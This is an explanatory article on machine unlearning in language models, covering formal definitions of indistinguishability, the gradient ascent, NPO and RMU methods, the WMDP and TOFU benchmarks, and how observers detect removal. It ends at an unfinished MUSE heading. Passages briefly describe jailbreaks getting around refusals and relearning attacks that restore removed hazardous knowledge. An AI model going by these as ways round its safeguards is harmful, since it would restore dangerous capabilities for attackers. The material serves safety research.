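# Making an unlearned language model indistinguishable from one that never learned the content

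## Unlearning and the model that never saw the data

Machine unlearning means removing chosen content from a machine-learning model after training. The content might be one person's details, a novel, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the strictest goal is a model that nobody could tell apart from one never trained on the content. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean only this, and that many papers use the word for other things, such as training a model to refuse certain questions.

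### What a language model computes

A language model is a function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

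The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This lowers the prediction loss, which is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the training text. In fine-tuning, the developer continues adjusting the weights on a smaller dataset picked for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers.

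A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's lists. The final step produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so a perplexity of 4 means the model was about as unsure as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. Ordinary prose usually scores low and gibberish high, so perplexity is a quick way to check whether a model's answers still read as language. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues ran this check by using GPT-2, a small older model, to score a model's answers from before and after unlearning, and then compared the two distributions.

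### The three models

Unlearning research compares three models. The original model was trained on all the data. The unlearned model is the result of applying a removal method to the original. The never-trained model went through the same training as the original, but without the content to be removed. Researchers also call it the retrained, retain-only or oracle model.

The forget set is the content to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should keep its abilities. In the simplest case, the two sets make up all the training data, so the model that never saw the forget set is the one trained only on the retain set. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines unlearning as finding a model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to those of the model that never saw the forget set, under a chosen measure of distance.

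To build the *TOFU* unlearning test, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set is the material on 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set is the material on the rest. Because the authors are fictional, they cannot appear in a model's pretraining data, so the experimenters know that any knowledge of them came from fine-tuning. Making the never-trained model also takes little compute, since the experimenters only have to repeat the short fine-tuning run without the forget set.

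There is no such shortcut for content learned in pretraining. The never-trained model then requires a new pretraining run, and a developer who could afford one would not need unlearning, since the new model would already be the desired product. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $490 million and took 246 million H100 chip-hours, though the estimate is highly uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. Retraining would not repeat the whole cost of development. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in research compute spending in 2024 went to the final runs of models it released. But a single deletion request could still cost half a billion dollars, and the next request would require another run. Training costs are also growing by a factor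 of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026.

### Three methods of removal

The cheaper route is post-hoc unlearning, which changes a model that already exists. Most methods of this kind fine-tune the original model on a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first part, the forget loss, damages performance on the forget set. The second, the retain loss, protects performance on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A common retain loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. Another penalises the model when its output probabilities on that set differ from the original model's. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

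Gradient ascent is the oldest of the three methods described here. Pretraining lowers the prediction loss on a text, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure with the sign flipped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being modified, with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Minimising this loss makes the forget-set answers less probable. The model learned the content by descending the training loss, so ascending that loss is meant to remove it.

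Gradient ascent can lower the log-probability of the forget set without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show the consequence with a toy classifier. Even after the classifier gives a forget example almost no probability, the gradient for that example stays about as large as before, so each further step changes the weights by about the same amount. In language models they observed "catastrophic collapse", in which general ability drops towards zero and the outputs turn to gibberish. When they used gradient ascent to remove two of TOFU's fictitious authors, the model came closest to the never-trained one at the sixth step and then quickly got worse. Stopping early helps, but the best stopping point varied from case to case with no pattern they could find.

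Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as the repair. It adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one and drops the preferred half of the pair, so nobody has to specify what the model *should* answer instead, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) puts it. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, the loss is

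$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}$$

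At the start the two models are the same and $W$ is 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. With $\beta = 1$, the weight on a forget-set example drops to about 0.18 once its answer is ten times less probable than under the original model, and to about 0.02 at a hundred times. The weight falls more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller, and in the limit of $\beta = 0$ NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple logistic model, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

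Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead of the output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer in the middle of the model and a single random direction $u$, which stays fixed. Writing $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at that layer when the model processes text $x$, and $M_0(x)$ for the original model's, the two losses are

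$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{forget set}}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{retain set}}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_0(x) \rVert^2$$

The constant $c$ sets the size of the target activations. Li and colleagues found it enough to adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. RMU thus replaces the model's activations on hazardous text with the same meaningless signal every time, while preserving its activations on other text. The later layers then receive little useful information. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show that the model consequently has low confidence in any token and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

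Researchers still use both NPO and RMU. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses NPO as its output-side method and RMU as its activation-side method. Researchers disagree, however, about how to classify these methods. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at real removal and RMU as suppression, meaning that the knowledge may stay in the model while its outputs no longer show it. Yoon and colleagues judge the methods more harshly, classing gradient ascent and NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation.

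The formulas give Yoon and colleagues some support, since none of them includes the never-trained model. Gradient ascent and NPO push the model away from the original, and RMU pushes it toward a random target, so any likeness to a model that never learned the content is a by-product. That likeness does sometimes appear, at least in part. After NPO with a retain loss, the models of Zhang and colleagues answered questions about the removed TOFU authors in fluent sentences of the usual form but with wrong facts, roughly as one would expect from a model never trained on data about them.

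### Two multiple-choice tests

Papers on removing hazardous knowledge mostly report two scores. The first comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They cover knowledge near the dangerous material as a proxy for it, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues withheld questions that experts flagged as sensitive, then used 122 of the withheld biology questions to check the proxy. Accuracy was similar on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

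The second score measures the general knowledge a model should keep after unlearning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual test for this, MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each prompt ends with "Answer:", and the experimenter takes the model's choice to be whichever of A, B, C and D it rates most probable as the next token. WMDP works in much the same way. Both tests offer four options, so blind guessing earns 25%.

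Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the WMDP biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 58.1% to 57.1%.

That is a success by the standard of capability, but it gives little evidence of how closely the model resembles a never-trained one, which Li and colleagues did not set out to measure. Their forget set was a sample of biology papers and of documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, chosen to represent whole fields of knowledge. It therefore does not correspond to a definite part of Zephyr's training data that one could leave out and retrain. A lower score also does not always mean a closer match to the never-trained model. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that never trained on some data may still give partly correct answers about it by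 using other things it has learned. A model that scores exactly at chance, or refuses every question, could therefore be further from the never-trained model than one that does a little better.

### Why remove content, and why hide the removal

Privacy law gave the field much of its early motivation. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would like language models to stop answering questions about them. A visible removal can defeat the purpose. If a model responds fluently to questions about other obscure people but breaks down when asked about one, anyone who tries that name learns that somebody wanted it removed. Chen and colleagues found that statistics of a model's outputs can reveal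 whether a given piece of data belonged to the forget set.

In copyright disputes, developers and rights holders may have different reasons to want an unlearned model to match one that never trained on the work. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles, and other rights holders have brought similar cases. A developer may not want its model to contain evidence that it once trained on a disputed work. The rights holder wants the benefit of the work removed, and any remaining difference from a never-trained model could be part of that benefit. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained without permission on someone else's worked mathematical solutions. Blocking the model from reciting the solutions would be easy, but if they also made it better at mathematics in general, that improvement should disappear too, unless a model that never saw them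 would have been just as good.

The safety case concerns hazardous knowledge. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Li and colleagues argue that a jailbroken model is much less useful to an attacker if the knowledge has been removed. A visible trace of the removal could help the attacker, though, by showing that the model once had the knowledge and on which topics. This would suggest where it might be worth trying relearning, which means fine-tuning the model on the removed content to bring the knowledge back. Li and colleagues say that their method does not protect openly released models against this. Even so, safety is the weakest of the three reasons for hiding the removal, because a model that has visibly lost the knowledge is still useless to a would-be poisoner. Ren and colleagues make a similar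 distinction, saying that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees that the content is gone, whereas for harmful knowledge it may be enough to control the model's outputs.

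## What indistinguishable means, and to which observer

Whether two models are indistinguishable depends on what access the observer has and how many responses they examine. A user who can only send prompts sees less than someone who has downloaded the weights, and a difference too small to notice in one response may be clear after four hundred. The formal definitions of unlearning specify some of these conditions and leave others to whoever applies them.

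### Exact unlearning

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers had to stop using their records. Researchers had already trained thousands of models on Biobank data, so deleting the files would not have been enough. Ginart and colleagues proposed that deletion should leave a model that looks as if it had learned only from the remaining records.

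To state this precisely, let $\text{Train}(D)$ be the model that results from training on a dataset $D$, let $F$ be the forget set, and let $D \setminus F$ be the data without it. A removal procedure $\text{Unlearn}$ is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr\big[\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \in S\big] = \Pr\big[\text{Train}(D \setminus F) \in S\big]$$

The left side is the probability that training on everything and then unlearning gives a result in $S$, and the right side is the same probability for a model never trained on the forget set. Ginart and colleagues wrote the condition for a single deleted record, and Yoon and colleagues use it for forget sets of any size. Retraining from scratch always satisfies the condition, so the only difficulty is satisfying it with less computation.

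The condition compares probabilities because training is random. Each run starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even when the starting weights and order are fixed, tiny rounding differences in the hardware build up over a run and can lead to very different final weights. If unlearning had to reproduce one particular model trained without the content, a second run of that same training would also fail the test. It is more sensible to require that unlearned models have the same distribution over weights as models trained without the content.

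For a very small model, researchers can estimate that spread directly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained a simple classifier 100 times with different random seeds to estimate the distribution of its weights with and without the forget set. Pretraining a large language model costs too much to repeat 100 times. Researchers usually have one unlearned model and at best a few that were never trained on the forget set, each a single draw from its distribution. Any difference between two such models is due partly to the removal and partly to randomness in the two training runs.

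### Allowing a small difference

Exact equality is rarely attainable without retraining, so most definitions allow some slack. In approximate unlearning, the distance between the two distributions must stay below a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\text{Dist}\big(\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F),\ \text{Train}(D \setminus F)\big) \le \tau$$

Ginart and colleagues already suggested a relaxation of this kind. Yoon and colleagues stress that several distance measures are reasonable, as long as the unlearned model is always compared with one retrained on the remaining data.

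One popular choice comes from differential privacy, a property of training procedures under which changing any one record barely changes the distribution of the resulting model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted it to deletion. Let $P$ be the distribution of unlearned models and $Q$ that of never-trained models. The two are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable if, for every set $S$ of models,

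$$P(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(S) + \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(S) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break this limit. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning again.

Guo and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy needs no removal step, because it never depended much on any one record. But such training usually makes the model a good deal less accurate. Deletion can also be easy without privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and looks up the closest ones, so deleting an example from the store removes its influence completely. Guo and colleagues see certified removal as a middle ground between retraining after every request,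 which takes a lot of computation, and training privately from the start, which reduces accuracy.

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) extended the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition to long sequences of additions and deletions. This matters because a small error left by each deletion can add up over thousands of requests.

Some later definitions loosen the comparison. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), the unlearned model has to match the output of some "certifying algorithm" run on the retain set, which need not be the developer's ordinary training procedure. If unlearning adds heavy noise to the weights, for instance, the reference can be a model that never saw the data, with the same noise added. The two could then be indistinguishable even if both were obviously worse than a normal model. This is acceptable if the aim is to remove the data's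 influence, but hiding that anything was removed requires the reference to be an ordinary model that never saw the data.

### Close in weights, close in behaviour

Two models can have nearly the same weights and still be distinguishable to someone who inspects them. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight, and that weight stays at zero if the example is absent. A removal method might shrink one of these weights from 5 to 0.001. The model is then very close to one that never saw the example, but anyone who looks at that weight can see that it is not zero and conclude that the example was in the training data. Large distances can also mislead, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights without changing any output.

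The other meaning concerns the distributions over weights, and here closeness does protect against every observer. Golatkar and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes $x$ drawn from $P$, of the log ratio of $x$'s probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Golatkar and colleagues define forgetting as a KL divergence of zero for any function of the weights an attacker might compute, such as the model's answers or its confidence. They show that no such function can have a larger divergence than the weights, so if the distributions over weights match, the behaviour must match too.

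Models with the same outputs may still have different weights and may react differently to further training. A later section covers knowledge that can remain in the weights without appearing in the outputs. For a user who sees only outputs, though, only behaviour matters, and Yoon and colleagues allow the distance between models to be measured on their outputs, once someone has specified the prompts and the rule for picking tokens.

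### How often the best detector is right

For behaviour, the most telling measure is the total variation distance. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \max_S \big(P(S) - Q(S)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. It also gives the accuracy of the best possible detector. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two models and shows the detector one response. Let $P$ and $Q$ now be the models' distributions over responses, and let $S$ be the set of responses for which the detector guesses the first model. Its accuracy is

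$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - Q(S)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(S) - Q(S)\big)$$

The best detector puts into $S$ every response that the first model is more likely to give than the second. The gap $P(S) - Q(S)$ then equals the total variation distance (TV), so the detector's accuracy is $(1 + \text{TV})/2$.

Suppose two models' responses differ only in how often they contain a marker phrase, such as "as far as I know", which appears in 45% of one model's responses and 55% of the other's. The total variation is 0.10, so the best detector is right 55% of the time on a single response, little better than guessing. With 100 independent responses, the detector can count those containing the phrase and guess the second model if the count exceeds 50, tossing a coin at exactly 50. The second model's count averages 55 with a standard deviation of about 5, so the cut-off is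 one standard deviation below the average and the detector is right about 84% of the time. With 400 responses, the cut-off is two standard deviations below the average, and accuracy rises to about 98%.

If the rates were 49.5% and 50.5%, a gap a tenth the size, an observer would need a hundred times as many responses, about 40,000, to reach 98% accuracy. A determined observer could still collect that many. A claim that two models are indistinguishable therefore means little unless it states how many responses the observer sees.

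A claim that two models are indistinguishable also means little unless it specifies the prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand touches the removed content, and the two models always respond differently to it and identically to everything else. On a randomly chosen prompt, the total variation distance between their responses is 0.001, and the best detector is right 50.05% of the time. But an observer who suspects the topic can ask about it directly and be right every time.

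By the same reasoning, if $\delta$ is zero, a detector that examines one complete model, weights included, can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. This limit is 52.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% for $\varepsilon = 3$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it is above 99.99%, so a guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 or more rules out almost nothing.

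### What the observer holds

The detector in the marker-phrase example had an advantage that real observers may lack, since it knew both rates in advance. What an observer can work out depends on which other models are available for comparison:

- Someone with only the unlearned model has to rely on general expectations of how models behave, which are enough to notice a breakdown on a single topic.
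- Someone who also has the original, perhaps because they saved an earlier release, can put the same prompts to both and see exactly where the answers changed.
- Someone with unrelated models of the same generation, from other developers, can learn what ordinary ignorance looks like and how much models normally vary. But these models also differ from the unlearned one in data, size and style, so a difference by itself is weak evidence of removal.
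- Someone with a never-trained twin, built in the same way but without the forget set, can make the comparison that the definitions call for. In practice this is usually a researcher working with small models or short fine-tuning runs.

Each of these people may see only outputs or may also have the weights. Golatkar and colleagues chose to defend against the observer with weights, because they thought it unclear how much a patient attacker could learn from outputs alone. Neel and colleagues also distinguish the model a developer publishes from whatever the developer keeps. Some of their methods add noise to the published model but store the noiseless version as the starting point for the next deletion. An intruder who gets into the developer's files can tell that the model wasn't retrained, even though an outsider with only the published version cannot.

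An observer who can compare the unlearned model with the original will always find a difference. This is expected if the forget set taught the original anything, because a model never trained on that set would also answer differently from the original. The difference therefore shows only that the procedure did something. Unlearning fails when the unlearned model differs from the never-trained model. A detector that separates the unlearned model from the original is thus weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, unless it is also tested on a never-trained model. Even then, comparison with a single never-trained model can mislead, because training runs vary. If two never-trained runs already differ by 45% to 55% on the marker phrase, the same gap between an unlearned model and one of them is not evidence of unlearning.

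However, Neel and colleagues note that the standard guarantees do not limit what an observer can infer by comparing the model before and after a deletion. They cite attacks of this kind on a method that actually retrains the affected part of the model. Because their own deletion step adds fresh noise, the pair of models together still satisfies differential privacy, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ doubled. A person whose deletion request must stay secret needs this stronger protection.

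### The Streisand effect

Removing content clumsily can reveal more to an observer than leaving the model alone. Golatkar and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect", after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In one method they tried on image classifiers, they gave the forget-set images random labels and continued training. Afterwards, the classifier spread its predictions for those images almost evenly over the possible classes. A retrained classifier was less confident about them than the original, but its predictions were much less evenly spread. The unusually even predictions made the images identifiable, although the method was supposed to hide them.

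Their results also illustrate why total failure on the forget set is the wrong target. When they removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a classifier retrained without them still got about 81% of them right, because it had learned the class from other pictures. Blocking the class from the output gave an error rate of 100% on the removed images, far above the retrained model's 19%.

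Golatkar and colleagues' own method added noise, mostly to weights that mattered for the forget set and not for the rest. This made the network's confidence on the removed images more like that of a retrained classifier, but in the same experiment error on new images rose from 14.4% to about 20%, while retraining left it at 14.6%. Their upper bound on the information left in the network was loose, at more than 20,000 nats. A KL divergence of one nat can already allow a detector to be right more than 80% of the time, so the bound gave no guarantee for deep networks, and the evidence for the method was its measured behaviour.

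### Why weights cannot prove which data a developer used

If a developer claims that a model never trained on a certain person's records, Thudi and colleagues argue that no inspection of the weights could confirm or refute the claim. Each training step changes the weights by an average over a small batch of examples. Quite different batches can have nearly the same average, so several datasets could often have produced the same weights.

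A dishonest developer can exploit this by forging the training log, which records the weights at each step and the batch that produced the next ones. For every step that used the disputed records, the developer searches for a substitute batch without them that gives almost the same update, and writes that batch into the log. An auditor who reruns the steps has to accept small mismatches, because hardware produces them even when the log is accurate. The forged log then passes as proof that the model was never trained on the records, although the developer has not changed any weights. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist for the usual training method under realistic assumptions, and demonstrate the forgery on standard models and datasets.

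They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a developer who claims to have unlearned something must let outsiders check which algorithm ran. They suggest doing this with verifiable computation, in which a program produces a proof that it was executed as stated. This is a strong argument against accepting the final weights, or a log the developer controls, as proof of deletion.

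Forgery is less of a problem for the comparison of distributions. Showing that weights *could* have come from the retain set is much weaker than showing that ordinary training on the retain set would be likely to produce them. Even if a forger could find batches without the novel that lead to a model able to recite it, ordinary training without the novel would almost never produce such a model. Comparing an unlearned model with models never trained on the content can therefore still reveal a failed removal, but it cannot prove the history of a model that passes.

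### Guarantees for language models, and their price

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU have no guarantee of this kind. Most of the theory assumes a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl so that training always heads for the same lowest value, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Guo and colleagues' method for linear models also needs a table with one entry for every pair of weights, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

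Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested how much the missing guarantees matter for small networks. They trained on some of a set of candidate examples, unlearned those, and used a detector to guess from the unlearned model which candidates had been in the training data. The detector had access to the algorithms, the starting weights and the order of the data, and had been trained on 50 earlier runs. From its score they calculated a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. For gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set, the bound was about 80 on an image task but only 0.17 for a small model trained on Shakespeare. The worst image result was 142.5, for a method whose guarantee holds only for convex losses. These figures are for removing thousands of images at once, which is harder than removing one. Two methods with valid guarantees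 for neural networks passed, but the bound for one of them stayed around zero even when its guaranteed $\varepsilon$ was as weak as 100,000, so some of the good results may be due to a weak test.

For language models, the surest guarantee is some form of retraining. A developer can split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To delete data, the developer then retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With twenty equal shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full run, unless the unwanted content is spread over all of them. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls the approach impractical for language models because storing, retraining and running so many models takes too much computation and memory. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes exact deletion by replaying a recorded training run without the unwanted data, which saves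 little computation if the data first appeared near the start.

*DP2Unlearning* offers a compromise that takes less compute than retraining from scratch and has a formal bound. The developer first trains a model under differential privacy and stores it, then trains a copy on the full data without differential privacy to recover the lost accuracy, and deploys that copy. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards the copy and trains the stored model on the retain set only. This last stage doesn't use the forget set, so the final model can reveal no more about it than the stored model did. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar design in which the developer protects the dataset before the first round of training.

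The method requires a private training stage before any request arrives. Each request then requires further training on the retain set, so the method saves computation only if that training is shorter than a full retraining run.

The bound also weakens as the forget set grows, because the $\varepsilon$ for a group of records is the $\varepsilon$ for one record multiplied by the number of records. If the private stage protects any one record with $\varepsilon = 1$, the 20 questions about a single TOFU author would have an $\varepsilon$ of 20, which excludes practically no detector. To extend the guarantee to content learned in pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain the whole model privately, and can't add that protection to an existing model.

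## Measuring how far an unlearned model is from a never-trained one

The formal definitions compare whole distributions over trained models, and nobody can train enough large language models to do that. Researchers instead compare model outputs, such as the probabilities of a few prepared answers or a hundred sampled responses to each question. This still requires at least one model that was never trained on the content.

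### Why a lower score can be worse

The simplest signs of forgetting are wrong answers to forget-set questions and little word overlap with the correct answers. ROUGE-L, the usual measure of this overlap, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. ROUGE-L recall is the fraction of the correct answer's words that are in this series.

A model that never saw the content still scores above zero on questions about it. Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE of 0.36 for Llama-2-7B on TOFU questions before it trained on the fictitious authors, and 0.98 afterwards. A question about an author's favourite genre already supplies much of the wording of the answer, and some guesses will be right. Accuracy can also be above zero without training on the content, as with the retrained image classifier that still recognised 81% of the deleted photographs.

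Refusing every question can bring ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, close to zero. In the TOFU experiments of *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), several methods scored far below the never-trained model, and their answers were mostly nonsense. The target should therefore be the never-trained model's score. Even matching that score proves little, since two models can have the same average overlap and give completely different answers.

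### TOFU: truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues built a comparison with a never-trained model into TOFU. For every question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same sentence pattern. If the correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, a wrong one names romance instead. The truth ratio compares the probabilities that a model gives to these prepared answers:

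$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \pi(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{\pi(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ the paraphrased correct answer, $w_i$ a wrong answer, and $|c|$ and $|w_i|$ their lengths in tokens. The exponents keep long answers from scoring low just because they are long. A model that has learned the fact gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, which lowers the ratio. In *Nullify* (2026), the original model's ratios peak sharply at about 0.57, while those of the never-trained models spread around 0.90. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

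Some later papers define the truth ratio differently. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) divides the correct answer's probability by the sum of the correct and wrong answers' probabilities, so the ratio rises with the model's knowledge.

To get from truth ratios to forget quality, the experimenter computes the ratio for every forget-set question under both the unlearned and the never-trained model. TOFU's three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

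$$D = \max_x \big|F_U(x) - F_N(x)\big|$$

where $F_U(x)$ is the fraction of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_N(x)$ is the same fraction for the never-trained model. Forget quality is the p-value of this gap, meaning the probability of one at least as large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the p-value as a series, which for $n$ questions per model becomes

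$$p = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} e^{-k^2 n D^2}$$

A value near 1 counts as strong forgetting, and a value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the models. Maini and colleagues rejected tests that compare only means or medians, because two distributions can have the same average but different shapes.

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the distance. For $D = 0.1$, it is about 0.99 with 40 questions (two authors), 0.27 with 200 and 0.04 with 400 (twenty authors), so the same distance can count as almost perfect forgetting or as failure. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is.

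This happened when Maini and colleagues compared the never-trained models with the plain pretrained Llama, which had not trained on any TOFU author. The p-values were 0.165, 0.030 and 0.003 on the small, medium and large forget sets. Solving the formula for $D$ gives distances of about 0.25, 0.15 and 0.13. The pretrained model therefore passed on the small set, where the distance was largest, and failed on the large set, where it was smallest. The sets contain different questions, so sample size is not the only thing that changed, but papers could avoid much of the confusion by reporting $D$ next to $p$.

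The pretrained model also knows nothing about the forgotten authors, but with enough questions the test could distinguish it from the never-trained model, which had learned the style of TOFU answers from training on the other authors. So lacking the knowledge is not enough to match the never-trained model.

A high p-value on a small forget set may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. Training randomness also adds uncertainty, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for repeating evaluations with several seeds. Maini and colleagues' checks are fairly reassuring about this randomness, because models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, without the forget set, had p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with one another on forgotten questions.

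### What forget quality leaves out

The truth ratio is computed from only six prepared answers, so it doesn't measure what the model would write. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to correct and wrong answers, and so get the same truth ratios as a never-trained model. They therefore pair forget quality with "model utility", which combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, none of four simple methods got a forget quality above 0.01 when removing two authors. On the larger forget sets, some methods scored much higher, but the resulting models were unusable, with one answer ending in "running running running".

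Newer methods get much higher scores. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports a forget quality of 0.99 for removing two authors, and *Nullify* reports 0.96 for removing ten and 0.58 for twenty. But the *Nullify* model declines to answer questions about the removed authors, whereas a TOFU model never trained on them makes up an answer, so an observer could tell the two apart from a response or two. This difference does not affect forget quality because a refusal is not one of the six prepared answers.

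Some papers now add a check for gibberish. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that a competing method passed the statistical test with a p-value of 0.58 but scored only 0.42 on the gibberish check, compared with 0.84 for the paper's own method. The paper marks the competing method's configuration as collapsed.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "forget quality." *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines it as the fraction by which unlearning reduces a judge's worst-case score on the forget set, without comparing the model to a never-trained one. Yoon and colleagues found that several papers run TOFU without its retrained reference and instead count how often the model fails to reproduce the answer.

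### MUSE: comparing signs of membership

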